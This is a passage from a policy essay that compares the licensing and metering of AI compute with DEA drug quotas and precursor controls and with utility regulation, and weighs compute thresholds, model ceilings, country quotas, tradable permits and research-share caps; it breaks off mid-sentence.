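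Setting quotas takes time, too. The DEA published its final quotas for 2026 on 5 January 2026, in *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026). Its proposal had used consumption figures from 2024, when stimulant use rose by 6.74%, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Caps 2026 Drug Production*. PolicyRisk's *DEA Boosts Amphetamine Quotas* reports that the agency later raised the 2026 limits for amphetamine and methylphenidate, another stimulant. Two-year-old figures are tolerable when demand grows by 7% a year, but they would be useless for AI compute, since OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold in two years.

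Drug licensing also slows science. A researcher must register to study a Schedule I drug, and the Department of Health and Human Services reviews the researcher's qualifications and study plan. The researcher must also find a lawful supplier. From 1968 to 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only registered source of marijuana for US research. Production quotas apply even to compounds that companies make for laboratories. In November 2026, the DEA adjusted its limits for several psychedelic and cannabis-related substances (Angell, 2026, *DEA Adjusts Cannabis-Related And Psychedelic Drug Production Quotas For 2026*).

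A drug stays in Schedule I partly because it has no accepted medical use, but the controls make it harder to do the research that might establish one. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 created a faster route for some Schedule I studies, including those funded by certain federal agencies. The total harm to science is hard to measure because studies that researchers never begin leave few records. A compute licence could have a similar effect if safety researchers needed permission to run the large experiments that would show whether a type of model was safe.

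### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

The DEA also controls chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The best evidence on this approach concerns methamphetamine, which illegal laboratories made from ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, common ingredients in cold and allergy medicines. In mid-1995 the US government shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of these ingredients nationally.

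Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the sudden shutdown as a natural experiment. They compared the methamphetamine market, drug use and crime before and after it. The abrupt timing helps their case, since slower influences on drug use, such as changing tastes or unemployment, are unlikely to have changed so sharply in the same month. The first effects were very large:

| Measure | Change after the shutdown |
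|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people under arrest | Fell 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

The drug's price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months, as producers found other sources of the chemicals. Although the shutdown only delayed the market's growth, it may still have been worthwhile, since it spared some people from addiction or a hospital stay in the meantime.

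The study covers one intervention, and a later paper, *Precursor to crime*, notes that the study used data only from California. Research on other restrictions has reached mixed conclusions. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that requiring a prescription for medicines containing the ingredients can reduce the number of small domestic laboratories, but they found no evidence of an effect on methamphetamine prices and thought production might move to other states. D'Este found more lasting benefits from limits on over-the-counter sales, which appeared to restrain both the methamphetamine epidemic and related crime. On balance, ingredient controls seem able to disrupt a market quickly, but the benefit lasts only while producers have no other supplier.

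### How compute compares

Few writers on AI policy have compared compute with controlled drugs in any detail. Comparisons with nuclear materials are more common. BlueDot Impact's *Primer on AI chips* notes that governments restrict the components of nuclear reactors and chemical agents as well as the finished products, and suggests that safeguarding advanced AI models may also require controlling what goes into them.

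| Feature | Controlled drugs | AI compute | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Three companies made nearly 90% of the opioid pills sold from 2006 to 2012 | Four companies design most leading chips, and TSMC makes the processors | Yes |
| Units | Billions of cheap pills | Millions of expensive chips | Yes, and chips are easier to count |
| Effect of use | The patient consumes the drug | The chip is ready for another job | No |
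| Approval of each use | A doctor prescribes for one patient | No equivalent | No |
| Location of the user | The drug has to reach the user | The user can be in another country | No |
| Source of harm | The drug itself | What people or models do with the compute | Only for drug ingredients |

Drug regulation carries over best on the supply side. A compute authority would have far fewer companies to supervise than the DEA, so it could investigate every applicant thoroughly. Having both sides report a transaction would work when a developer rents chips from a provider, because each could report the same chip-hours, but not when the developer owns the chips. US export law already has a rough equivalent of registered handlers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a rule that lets chip factories avoid a licence requirement for certain exports if authorised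 designers or approved packaging companies vouch for the chips.

A record of chip sales is much less informative than a record of drug sales, however, because chips are reusable. A pharmacy that receives 10,000 tablets can dispense only 10,000 tablets. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. About 800 of these chips could therefore reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in one year, and again the next year without anyone buying more hardware. A version of ARCOS for chips would show who was able to train a large model, but only metering would show whether they had done so. Unlike pills, chips could eventually help regulators track their use. The *Compute governance literature review* describes proposals for chips that would report what they have been used for or contact a licensing server.

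Because chips are reusable, a government that cuts off supply would also affect AI developers more slowly than drug producers. Methamphetamine producers use up their ingredients, so a shortage affects them almost immediately, while an AI developer that cannot buy new chips can keep using the ones it has. But chip suppliers would take longer to replace. Drug producers found new sources of chemicals within months, whereas a new manufacturer of advanced chips would need years to build factories and master the process.

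Compute also has no equivalent of a prescription. Many controlled drugs are useful as well as dangerous, so the Act relies on doctors to judge whether a particular patient needs one. The same chips can train a chatbot or model the climate, and no profession decides which customers need them. Licensing proposals mostly use the quantity of compute instead, so regulators would examine large users and leave small ones alone. This is simpler than a prescription system, but it allows small harmful uses and burdens large harmless ones.

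Tracking chip shipments also misses remote use, because no chip crosses a border when an organisation rents compute through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting as an easy option for organisations that US rules bar from buying chips. Congress was considering a bill to bring some foreign remote access under export controls, which would require more customer identity checks.

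Drug law has also had to adapt to remote services. A rule that the DEA issued on 30 November 2026 lets qualified clinicians prescribe controlled drugs by video without first seeing the patient in person. They will have to meet new registration, record-keeping and monitoring requirements, according to *DEA final rule creates long-awaited special registration for telemedicine prescribing* (Landi, 2026). *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the registration requirement starts on 1 January 2027 and covers stimulants, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and the opioid buprenorphine. A government could similarly require a special licence to rent large amounts of compute to customers it cannot easily inspect. But a remote compute customer may receive only a file, such as the weights of a trained model, which it can copy as often as it likes,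 whereas a patient who gets a prescription by video still collects a physical drug from a registered pharmacy.

Finally, compute is not harmful in itself. Oxycodone can kill the person who takes it, so the number of tablets in circulation is at least a rough measure of the danger. Compute is more like ephedrine, an ingredient that most people use for ordinary purposes but a few could use to make something dangerous. But chemistry limits how much methamphetamine a producer can make from a kilogram of ephedrine, while better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the same amount of compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such improvements, together with smuggling and weak enforcement, have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds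 and limits on access to finished models.

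## How utilities are metered and licensed, and what carries over to compute

Electricity, gas and water companies also meter what they sell and need permission to operate, but governments regulate them mainly because most customers have no other supplier. Some people who compare compute to a utility would give compute providers a duty to serve every customer, others expect compute to become a commodity sold by the unit, and others would attach conditions to a data centre's power connection. States have begun to pass laws that set such conditions, but the laws rely on measurements of power and water, not AI.

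### The bargain between a utility and the state

A US electric utility usually holds a certificate from a state commission that lets it build and operate in an area, and the state usually keeps competitors from running a second set of wires there. In return, the company must serve everyone in the area who asks and pays. It can disconnect customers for not paying or for tampering with the meter, but not for using the electricity in ways it disapproves of.

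The commission also controls prices. California law requires a utility's charges to be "just and reasonable", as GovBuddy's *SB 886* (2026) records. Commissions typically start with the total revenue a company may collect in a year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (value of plant × allowed rate of return)

Suppose a utility owns wires and power stations worth $10 billion, has an allowed return of 7%, and spends $2 billion a year on everything else. It may collect $2.7 billion a year. If it sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 13.5 cents. The commission can exclude spending it considers imprudent, and shareholders then pay for it. The formula protects customers from monopoly prices, but it rewards the company for building more than it needs, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962.

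Individual plants may need approval too. According to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 887* (2026), the state's Energy Commission has sole authority to certify thermal power plants, and its certificate replaces local and state permits. A compute licence could work the same way, so that a developer would deal with one authority instead of several.

### What makes an electricity meter trustworthy

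The utility usually owns the meter and gains if the reading is too high. Regulators therefore limit the meter's error, approve each design before anyone installs it, and give customers a way to challenge a reading.

The US standard for precise electricity meters, ANSI C12.20, has accuracy classes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which are the maximum percentage errors under reference conditions. The international IEC 62053 standards include classes 1 and 2 for ordinary meters, and 0.2S and 0.5S for more precise ones. EU law also limits errors outside the laboratory. A single-phase meter in the EU's middle class, B, may be wrong by up to 2% between 5 and 30 °C, and by up to 4% in extreme cold or heat.

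Meters become less accurate as they age, so utilities test samples of installed meters. In Germany, the calibration of an electronic meter expires after eight years unless tests on a sample from the same batch extend it. In Great Britain, an installed meter may read at most 2.5% too high or 3.5% too low. A customer who doubts a reading can complain to the supplier and then have an independent examiner test the meter.

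| Safeguard | Electricity | Nearest equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy class | Maximum error, often between 0.2% and 2% | None agreed |
| Type approval | A laboratory tests the design before sale | Testing a provider's metering software, or a counter built into the chip |
| Periodic testing | Utilities test samples of installed meters | Running a job of known size and checking the reading |
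| Seals | A broken seal shows that someone opened the meter | Tamper-evident hardware and signed software |
| Disputes | An independent examiner tests the meter | An auditor compares the reading with bills and job records |

Compute metering is far from these standards, since the datasheet projections that Li and colleagues checked were off by tens of per cent for some chips. Such errors matter most near a threshold. If a meter were accurate to within 2%, the regulator would be unsure only about training runs very close to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With errors of up to 30%, a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP could produce any reading from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

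Electricity is also easier to meter because the buyer and the seller have opposite interests. A utility loses money when a meter reads low, and a customer loses money when it reads high, so each has a reason to look for errors. A cloud company and its customer have the same conflict over chip-hours, but not over FLOP, because the customer isn't billed for FLOP. When a developer runs its own chips, nobody else has a financial reason to correct its usage figures. Independent testing would therefore matter more for compute than for electricity.

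Even accurate meters help a government only if it receives the readings. Data centres that buy power from the grid have meters for billing. Yet according to the California Assembly's *AB 1577* (2026), the legislator behind one of California's 2026 laws said the state lacked accurate figures on how many data centres it had, where they were and how much energy they used.

### Compute providers with a duty to serve

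The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. In 1966, the US Federal Communications Commission began to study whether to regulate computing services sold over telephone lines. It decided against regulating them in 1971, largely because the market was competitive.

The idea has returned because a few companies now own most of the compute. Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for applying tools from utility law to concentrated parts of the AI industry, including cloud computing. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites a law article by Ava DiNunzio on data centres as essential public infrastructure. DiNunzio compares Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to a "vertically integrated monopoly" because they sell cloud services and own the data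 centres that run them.

A compute provider with a duty to serve would have to publish its terms and offer them to all similar customers. It could not reserve scarce chips for its own AI laboratory while turning competitors away. Such favoritism is a reasonable concern, since Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind.

A duty to serve can make access fair, but it does little to find dangerous models or prevent misuse. It would also work against slowing AI development. A utility has to plan enough capacity for the demand it expects, so a compute provider under the same rule would have to keep adding chips, and the provider would earn a return on each one under the revenue formula. Chips fit that formula poorly because they lose much of their value within a few years, whereas a power line can last for decades.

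### Whether compute is a natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more companies could. If C is the cost of producing a given output, the condition for splitting the total output Q between two companies is:

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂), where q₁ + q₂ = Q

The condition has to hold for every such split, and for splits among more companies. Local electricity wires usually meet it, because a second company would have to run its own wires down the same streets, and the two would divide the same number of customers between them.

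AI data centres are probably not natural monopolies, meaning markets that one company can supply at lower cost than several. Chips make up much of the cost of a large AI data centre, and splitting 100,000 chips equally between two companies leaves the total number needed about the same. A bigger company may still get discounts and spread its software costs over more chips. Large training runs also work best on chips that are close together, which favours large sites, but different companies can own those sites.

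The market also looks more like an oligopoly than a monopoly. Five companies share most of the world's AI compute, and CoreWeave has won business from leading developers. Concentration at this level could still lead to high prices or favouritism. But DiNunzio's comparison is mainly about vertical integration, and a company can own both its data centres and its cloud service without being the cheapest supplier for the whole market.

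Chip manufacturing comes closer, since TSMC and its lithography supplier, ASML, both have enormous fixed costs and few or no rivals. But a technical lead may explain their positions as much as those costs do, and a US state commission would have little power over the prices of a Taiwanese or Dutch company.

A legislature doesn't need to prove that an industry is a natural monopoly before regulating its prices. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld a limit on what Chicago's grain elevators, which nine firms controlled, could charge, because the business affected the public interest. Similar grounds could justify a rule against compute providers discriminating between customers. A protected market would be much harder to justify because it would remove existing competition.

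### Compute sold by the unit

Selling something by the unit does not make it a utility. Petrol stations, for example, sell fuel by the litre but have no monopoly. The new futures contracts on chip rental prices similarly treat compute as a commodity, but they don't entitle anyone to buy it or require anyone to ask permission.

Compute is also less interchangeable than electricity. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station produced it, but the work done in a chip-hour depends on the chip, its memory and its connections to other chips. As a result, 10,000 chip-hours scattered across several cities are usually less useful for training than 10,000 in one cluster.

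A reliable unit of compute would let a government use prices instead of permits. Some utilities charge households more per unit as their consumption rises. A government could add a similar surcharge to chip-hours above a set amount, which would discourage very large projects without requiring an official to judge each one. The richest developers might pay it, so a surcharge would be a weak way to stop a particular training run.

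### Data centres as customers of utilities

On 21 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed seven laws on data centres. He had vetoed a water-reporting bill the year before, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements. Public opposition to data centres had grown since then. In a July poll, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed having an AI data centre in their community (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*).

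| Law | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| SB 886 | Large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause |
| AB 2383 | Special electricity rates cover the cost of supplying data centres |
| SB 1168 | The utilities commission studies further changes to rates |
| AB 1577 | Data centres report their energy use |
| AB 2469 | Developers disclose water plans and pay for water infrastructure before getting a local permit |
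| AB 2619 | Data centres report their water use to get or renew a business licence |
| SB 887 | Data centres lose blanket exemptions from environmental review |

SB 886 has the most detailed financial terms. It covers data centres that sign a new agreement from 2027 onwards to take power from the high-voltage transmission grid. California's utilities commission must set the terms by January 2028. A data centre that leaves within ten years, or uses much less power than it promised, must pay a fee that at least covers the missing revenue. A data centre that had promised to pay $20 million a year and left after four years would owe about $120 million. Applicants must also disclose whether they have asked for power for the same project elsewhere, which helps utilities avoid building for demand that never arrives.

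AB 2383 deals with the cost of generating the power. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says a data centre can reduce what it pays for this by using its own zero-emission power. Data centres will also bear more of the cost of preventing and paying for wildfires, according to *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. SB 1168 is much weaker because its enacted text only requires the commission to assess possible rates (GovBuddy, *SB 1168*, 2026), though Maxwell groups it with the bills that require new rates.

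The water laws come closer to licensing. Under AB 2469, a local government cannot approve a new data centre until the developer has supplied a water assessment and agreed to pay for any pipes or treatment works the centre needs. Meeting these conditions does not entitle the developer to approval, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026). AB 2619 requires operators to report their water use under penalty of perjury, so a deliberately false report is a crime, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026).

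### What these laws measure

AB 1577 is the law most like a meter for AI, but it covers data centres' electricity rather than their AI computing. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), a data centre of 10 megawatts or more must report its monthly energy use, its maximum load, the electrical capacity of its computing equipment, and the ratio of its total energy use to the energy that equipment uses. It does not have to report how many chips it has, who rents them or what they run. The state will publish only anonymous totals and cannot reveal a specific customer's energy use.

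Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told a hearing that she was not trying to stop AI but wanted the state to know what demands it would face on the grid, GovTech reported. Business groups called the reporting burdensome, impractical and a security risk to critical infrastructure. The bill was expected to cost the state a modest $1.2 million in the first year and $915,000 a year after that.

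Unlike AB 1577, an earlier bill by Bauer-Kahan covered the energy used to train AI models. As introduced in January 2025, AB 222 would have made developers publish that energy use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 222* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the Assembly passed the bill but the Senate held it.

Energy use would be a poor substitute for a compute meter. South Dakota's largest data centre is a 30-megawatt cryptocurrency mine whose electricity bill could look much like an AI developer's, although patterns in power use can offer clues about training. California's 10-megawatt reporting threshold is also high for this purpose. A site of that size holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion. At 40% utilisation, these could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A data centre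 just below the threshold could therefore train a model large enough to fall under the EU's rules without reporting any data to California.

Exemptions create another gap. AB 1577 exempts publicly funded national security facilities. The California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy warned in June that similar wording in SB 887 might let large AI data centres avoid the rules as governments rely on AI for security. A compute law would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

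### Using the power connection as a checkpoint

State utility regulators now have considerable influence over where companies build AI data centres. As of early 2026, 27 states had pending bills on how to serve very large electricity users, according to PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026). Idaho later required a commission-approved contract for any new user above 50 megawatts. The contract must show that the customer will pay its share of the cost and that serving it will not harm others.

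Other states have used blunter measures. Texas ordered an audit of data centres waiting for a connection, and New York temporarily paused some environmental permits for the largest new sites, as Pillsbury describes. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted 47 data-centre measures that states had adopted in their 2026 sessions by the end of July, 16 of which imposed new regulations. Concern about AI motivates some of the activists, but Bernard found almost none of it in the state bills.

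A legislature could add AI conditions to these contracts, for example by refusing a connection to any data centre that will not keep compute records. Owners of new sites would have a strong reason to comply because they cannot operate without power. But the utility's customer is the data centre's owner, who may not know what a tenant is training. The condition would also miss existing sites unless the law covered them, and some large data centres could avoid it by generating their own power with gas turbines. Utility regulators would also need different staff to assess training runs, because their expertise is in matters such as allocating the cost of a substation.

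Utility contracts could make it harder to slow AI down later. SB 886 penalises a data centre that uses less power than it committed to. If a government imposed a compute cap that left chips idle, the owner might owe a large fee and would have a strong reason to oppose the cap. A cap that moved compute from research to customers would be less of a problem, since the chips would keep running. Drafters could also include a waiver for reductions ordered by a compute regulator.

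### Starting from refusal or from access

Drug law denies access by default, and the main question is who should get it, whereas a utility has to serve its customers, and the debate is about price and terms. Ava Community Energy (2026), a Californian power supplier, says the state's debate has shifted from whether to encourage large electricity users to the conditions for serving them.

The difference determines who suffers from delay. A researcher whose DEA application takes a year goes without the drug, while a customer who waits a year for a utility connection can complain to the commission that the company has failed in its duty. A compute law has to adopt one of these defaults, because a provider cannot be required both to serve everyone unconditionally and to turn away suspicious customers.

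The law could set different defaults for small and large customers. Idaho already does something like this for electricity, requiring a special contract for a 50-megawatt data centre but not for a household. Similarly, a compute provider might have to serve small customers on published terms, while very large customers would need a licence before the provider could accept them.

Utility law offers good methods for measuring compute and sharing its costs, but to prevent large customers from using compute dangerously, a regulator also needs the power to refuse them access. A data centre that raises its neighbours' electricity bills can mostly solve the problem by paying for the grid upgrade. But a developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid may not be able to pay for the damage, and paying in advance would not make the model safer.

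## Writing the licence: who needs one, and how much compute it allows

A law that lets a regulator refuse access to compute must specify what a licence covers, how large a project must be before it needs one, and how much compute the holder may use. The laws now in force deal mainly with size. They require large developers to report on their models but let them decide how much compute to use. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would limit that amount.

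### What the licence covers

A government could license the company, the data centre, the chip or the individual training run. The choice matters most when a project uses several sites. Suppose a developer rents 12,000 chips for one training run, with 4,000 in each of three data centres owned by three different providers.

If the licence attaches to the company, the developer applies once and all 12,000 chips count, along with any others it uses. This suits a government that wants to slow AI development, because experiments and internal inference count too, not only training runs. The drafters have to stop a company from dividing its work among subsidiaries. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) handles a similar problem by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own.

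A data-centre licence would put the duty on the three providers instead. Buildings are easier to find than training runs, but each provider would see only a third of this project. If the law covered sites with more than 10,000 chips, none of the three would need a licence. Executive Order 14110 had this weakness, since its test for large clusters applied to one data centre at a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would avoid the problem by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

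Under export controls, a seller needs a licence to ship chips, and whether it gets one depends on the buyer and the destination. Such a licence has little effect on what the buyer does afterwards, because a chip can run a different job every day. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes a chip licence that would run out after a set number of operations. The chip would then need a new authorisation, and a regulator could switch off a model by withholding it. Aguirre thinks today's chips already have the hardware for a first version of this scheme. Ansari's review found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant operation counter, which gives reason to doubt at least that part of it.

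To license a single training run, the regulator would need an estimate of the compute before the run started, and could then attach conditions to that model, such as a safety test halfway through. This kind of licence best suits a government that wants to find models that need testing. It would be a poor way to slow development, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments that no such licence would cover. The law would also have to say what happens when a run fails and the developer starts again, because a second attempt can double the compute without producing a larger model.

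Drafters can combine these approaches. Scher and colleagues would require approval for individual runs as well as monitoring of the buildings. Aguirre would add tiered licences for models. Developers of the least capable models would only have to file a simple notification, while developers of the most capable would have to provide quantitative safety guarantees before development begins.

### Where duties begin

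Laws and proposals set their thresholds at very different amounts of compute. The last column of this table shows how long 5,000 chips would take to reach each threshold if every chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% utilisation.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Type | Time for 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP for one model | Notice to the European Commission, safety testing, incident reports | Reporting duty, plus safety duties | 58 days |
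| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations for one model | Reports on training plans and safety tests | Reporting duty | 1.6 years |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models (revoked) | 10^23 operations | The same reports | Reporting duty | 14 hours |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Reports on location and total computing power | Reporting duty | Does not apply |
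| California's SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations for one model | Published safety documents, incident reports | Reporting duty | 1.6 years |
| Proposed international agreement, lower line | 10^22 FLOP for one training run | Approval and monitoring | Permission | 83 minutes |
| Proposed international agreement, upper line | 10^24 FLOP for one training run | A ban | Prohibition | 6 days |

Neither the EU nor California requires permission to train a model of any size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it does.

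The Commission's 2025 guidelines set two more thresholds. A model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. This status brings lighter documentation duties. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Without this second rule, a company could start from an existing large model and report only the training it had added.

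Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a specialised model might be dangerous at a far smaller size. The order's cluster threshold applied to chips in a single data centre connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at the threshold would have had about 100,000 chips of the speed assumed in the table, and at 40% utilisation it could have performed 10^26 operations in 29 days. The order's two main thresholds were therefore fairly well matched. The government would have learned from the cluster reports who could train such a model in about a month, and from the model reports who was doing it.

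The order's main threshold, 10^26 operations, outlasted the order in state legislation. California's vetoed SB 1047 used it, and so did SB 53 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. Very few models had reached that level when Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI, through laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

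SB 53 also has a revenue test, which limits its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised the figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. The California State Assembly analysis lists other concessions, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that from 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission, by contrast, can revise its threshold without new legislation. California's arrangement gives companies more certainty, but it is slow for a threshold that may need to change every year.

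Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, a new California bill, would lower the state's compute threshold to the EU's by applying SB 53's duties from 10^25 FLOP, Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB*. It would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reports. Developers could still start training without permission, so this power falls between a reporting duty and a licence, and the regulator would not have to approve every harmless project in advance.

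In their proposed international agreement, Scher and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. They argue that the limit should be conservative because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Their ban would start below the amount of compute used to train some existing models. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale.

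The 16-chip limit helps enforce these thresholds. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and nearly five years to perform 10^24. An owner within the chip limit could therefore secretly cross the approval threshold, but would find it hard to reach the banned level. This protection would weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every nine months, developers five years from now would need only about 10^22 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^24 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, a restriction that is much harder to check than a chip limit.

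They acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, end the US lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. The plan is better evidence of how low a threshold would have to be to stop frontier training than of what governments are likely to agree to.

### A ceiling for every model

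The simplest limit is an absolute ceiling, which applies to everyone however much compute they own. Keep the Future Human proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a system can run. The second limit is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s working on one AI system. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, so the authority would know about a model well before it reached either limit.

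Aguirre's ceiling is 1,000 times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. He intends his ceiling to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, and relies on liability and safety rules for weaker systems. He concedes that a compute limit would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit was quite low.

He also acknowledges that as chips got faster, the speed limit would apply to smaller clusters and eventually perhaps to single chips, and that better algorithms might require a lower limit or make compute largely irrelevant. At the nine-month halving rate, abilities that take 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about seven and a half years. A government that adopted the ceiling would need to keep lowering it, and each reduction would affect more ordinary users.

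A ceiling for each model also does not restrict how many models a company trains or how many experiments it runs. A developer could train ten models just below 10^27 FLOP and use what it learned from each to improve the next. To slow a company down, a government has to limit its total research compute.

### Quotas for countries

The US briefly adopted a rule that would have limited compute by country. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing for advanced chips to most of the world. It put countries into three groups:

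- The US and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips with few restrictions.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off.
- The remaining countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, each had a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027.

The quotas had several exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents did not count towards them, and a government could double its country's quota by signing a technology agreement with the US. Companies that met US security standards could apply for a separate allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. The largest cloud companies could get general approval to build abroad, as long as they placed no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-group country. The rule also required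 a licence to export the weights of some unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

The rule never came fully into effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia and other companies had lobbied against it. Because the quotas never operated, nobody knows whether they would have kept large training runs in allied countries or sent buyers to Chinese suppliers.

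The quotas could influence where companies built data centres, but they were poorly suited to finding dangerous projects. A quota of 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days at 40% utilisation if the chips were all in one place, but not if they were spread among hospitals, banks and universities. A country's total also doesn't show who is using the chips, because a customer anywhere can rent them.

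Any such scheme is likely to face the diplomatic objection. Chip quotas rank countries by how much the exporter trusts them, and countries in the middle resent their ranking. An international agreement might avoid some of that resentment if members negotiated their own allowances, but they would then disagree about whether to divide compute by population, economic output or existing capacity.

### Permits that companies can trade

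A government could also fix the total amount of research compute and let companies trade shares of it. The best-known precedent is the US acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990. Power stations received allowances for sulphur dioxide and handed in one for every ton they emitted. Stations that could cut pollution cheaply did so and sold their spare allowances to those that could not.

Suppose two AI companies each use 80 units of compute for research, and a government wants to reduce the total from 160 to 100. It gives each company permits for 50 units. If the first company values an extra unit at $30 million and the second at $10 million, the second might sell the first ten permits for between $10 million and $30 million each. The companies then use 60 and 40 units, both are better off than before the trade, and the total is still 100.

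Tradable permits would let a regulator control total compute without judging which company's research is most valuable. A new company could enter the industry by buying permits. But with only five to ten frontier developers, the permit market would be small, and a rich company could buy permits just to keep them from a competitor. The government would also have to choose between selling the permits and giving them away. Free permits would reward the companies that had used the most compute in the past.

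Trading could be riskier for compute permits than for pollution permits. A ton of sulphur dioxide does broadly similar damage whichever company emits it, so the regulator can let the market decide who emits, but a unit of research compute may be much more dangerous at a careless company than at a careful one, and trading could move it to the careless one. Letting companies save permits for later, as the acid rain programme did, would also be risky, because a company could save several years' worth and use them all on one enormous training run. A workable scheme would probably need permits that expire and a limit on how many any company could hold.

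### Shares of a company's compute

A share cap limits the percentage of a company's compute that may go to research. The regulator doesn't have to choose a number of FLOP or divide a national total. Each company can keep growing, and it can still earn revenue from the chips it moves out of research.

Growth is the method's main weakness. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research, and the law sets a cap of 40%. The company can comply in two ways:

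| | Total compute | Research | Other uses | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Complying by cutting research | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Complying by growing | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |

A company that cuts research to 40 units loses a third of its research compute. A company that grows to 150 units loses none. In general, a company can keep research at its present level once its total reaches:

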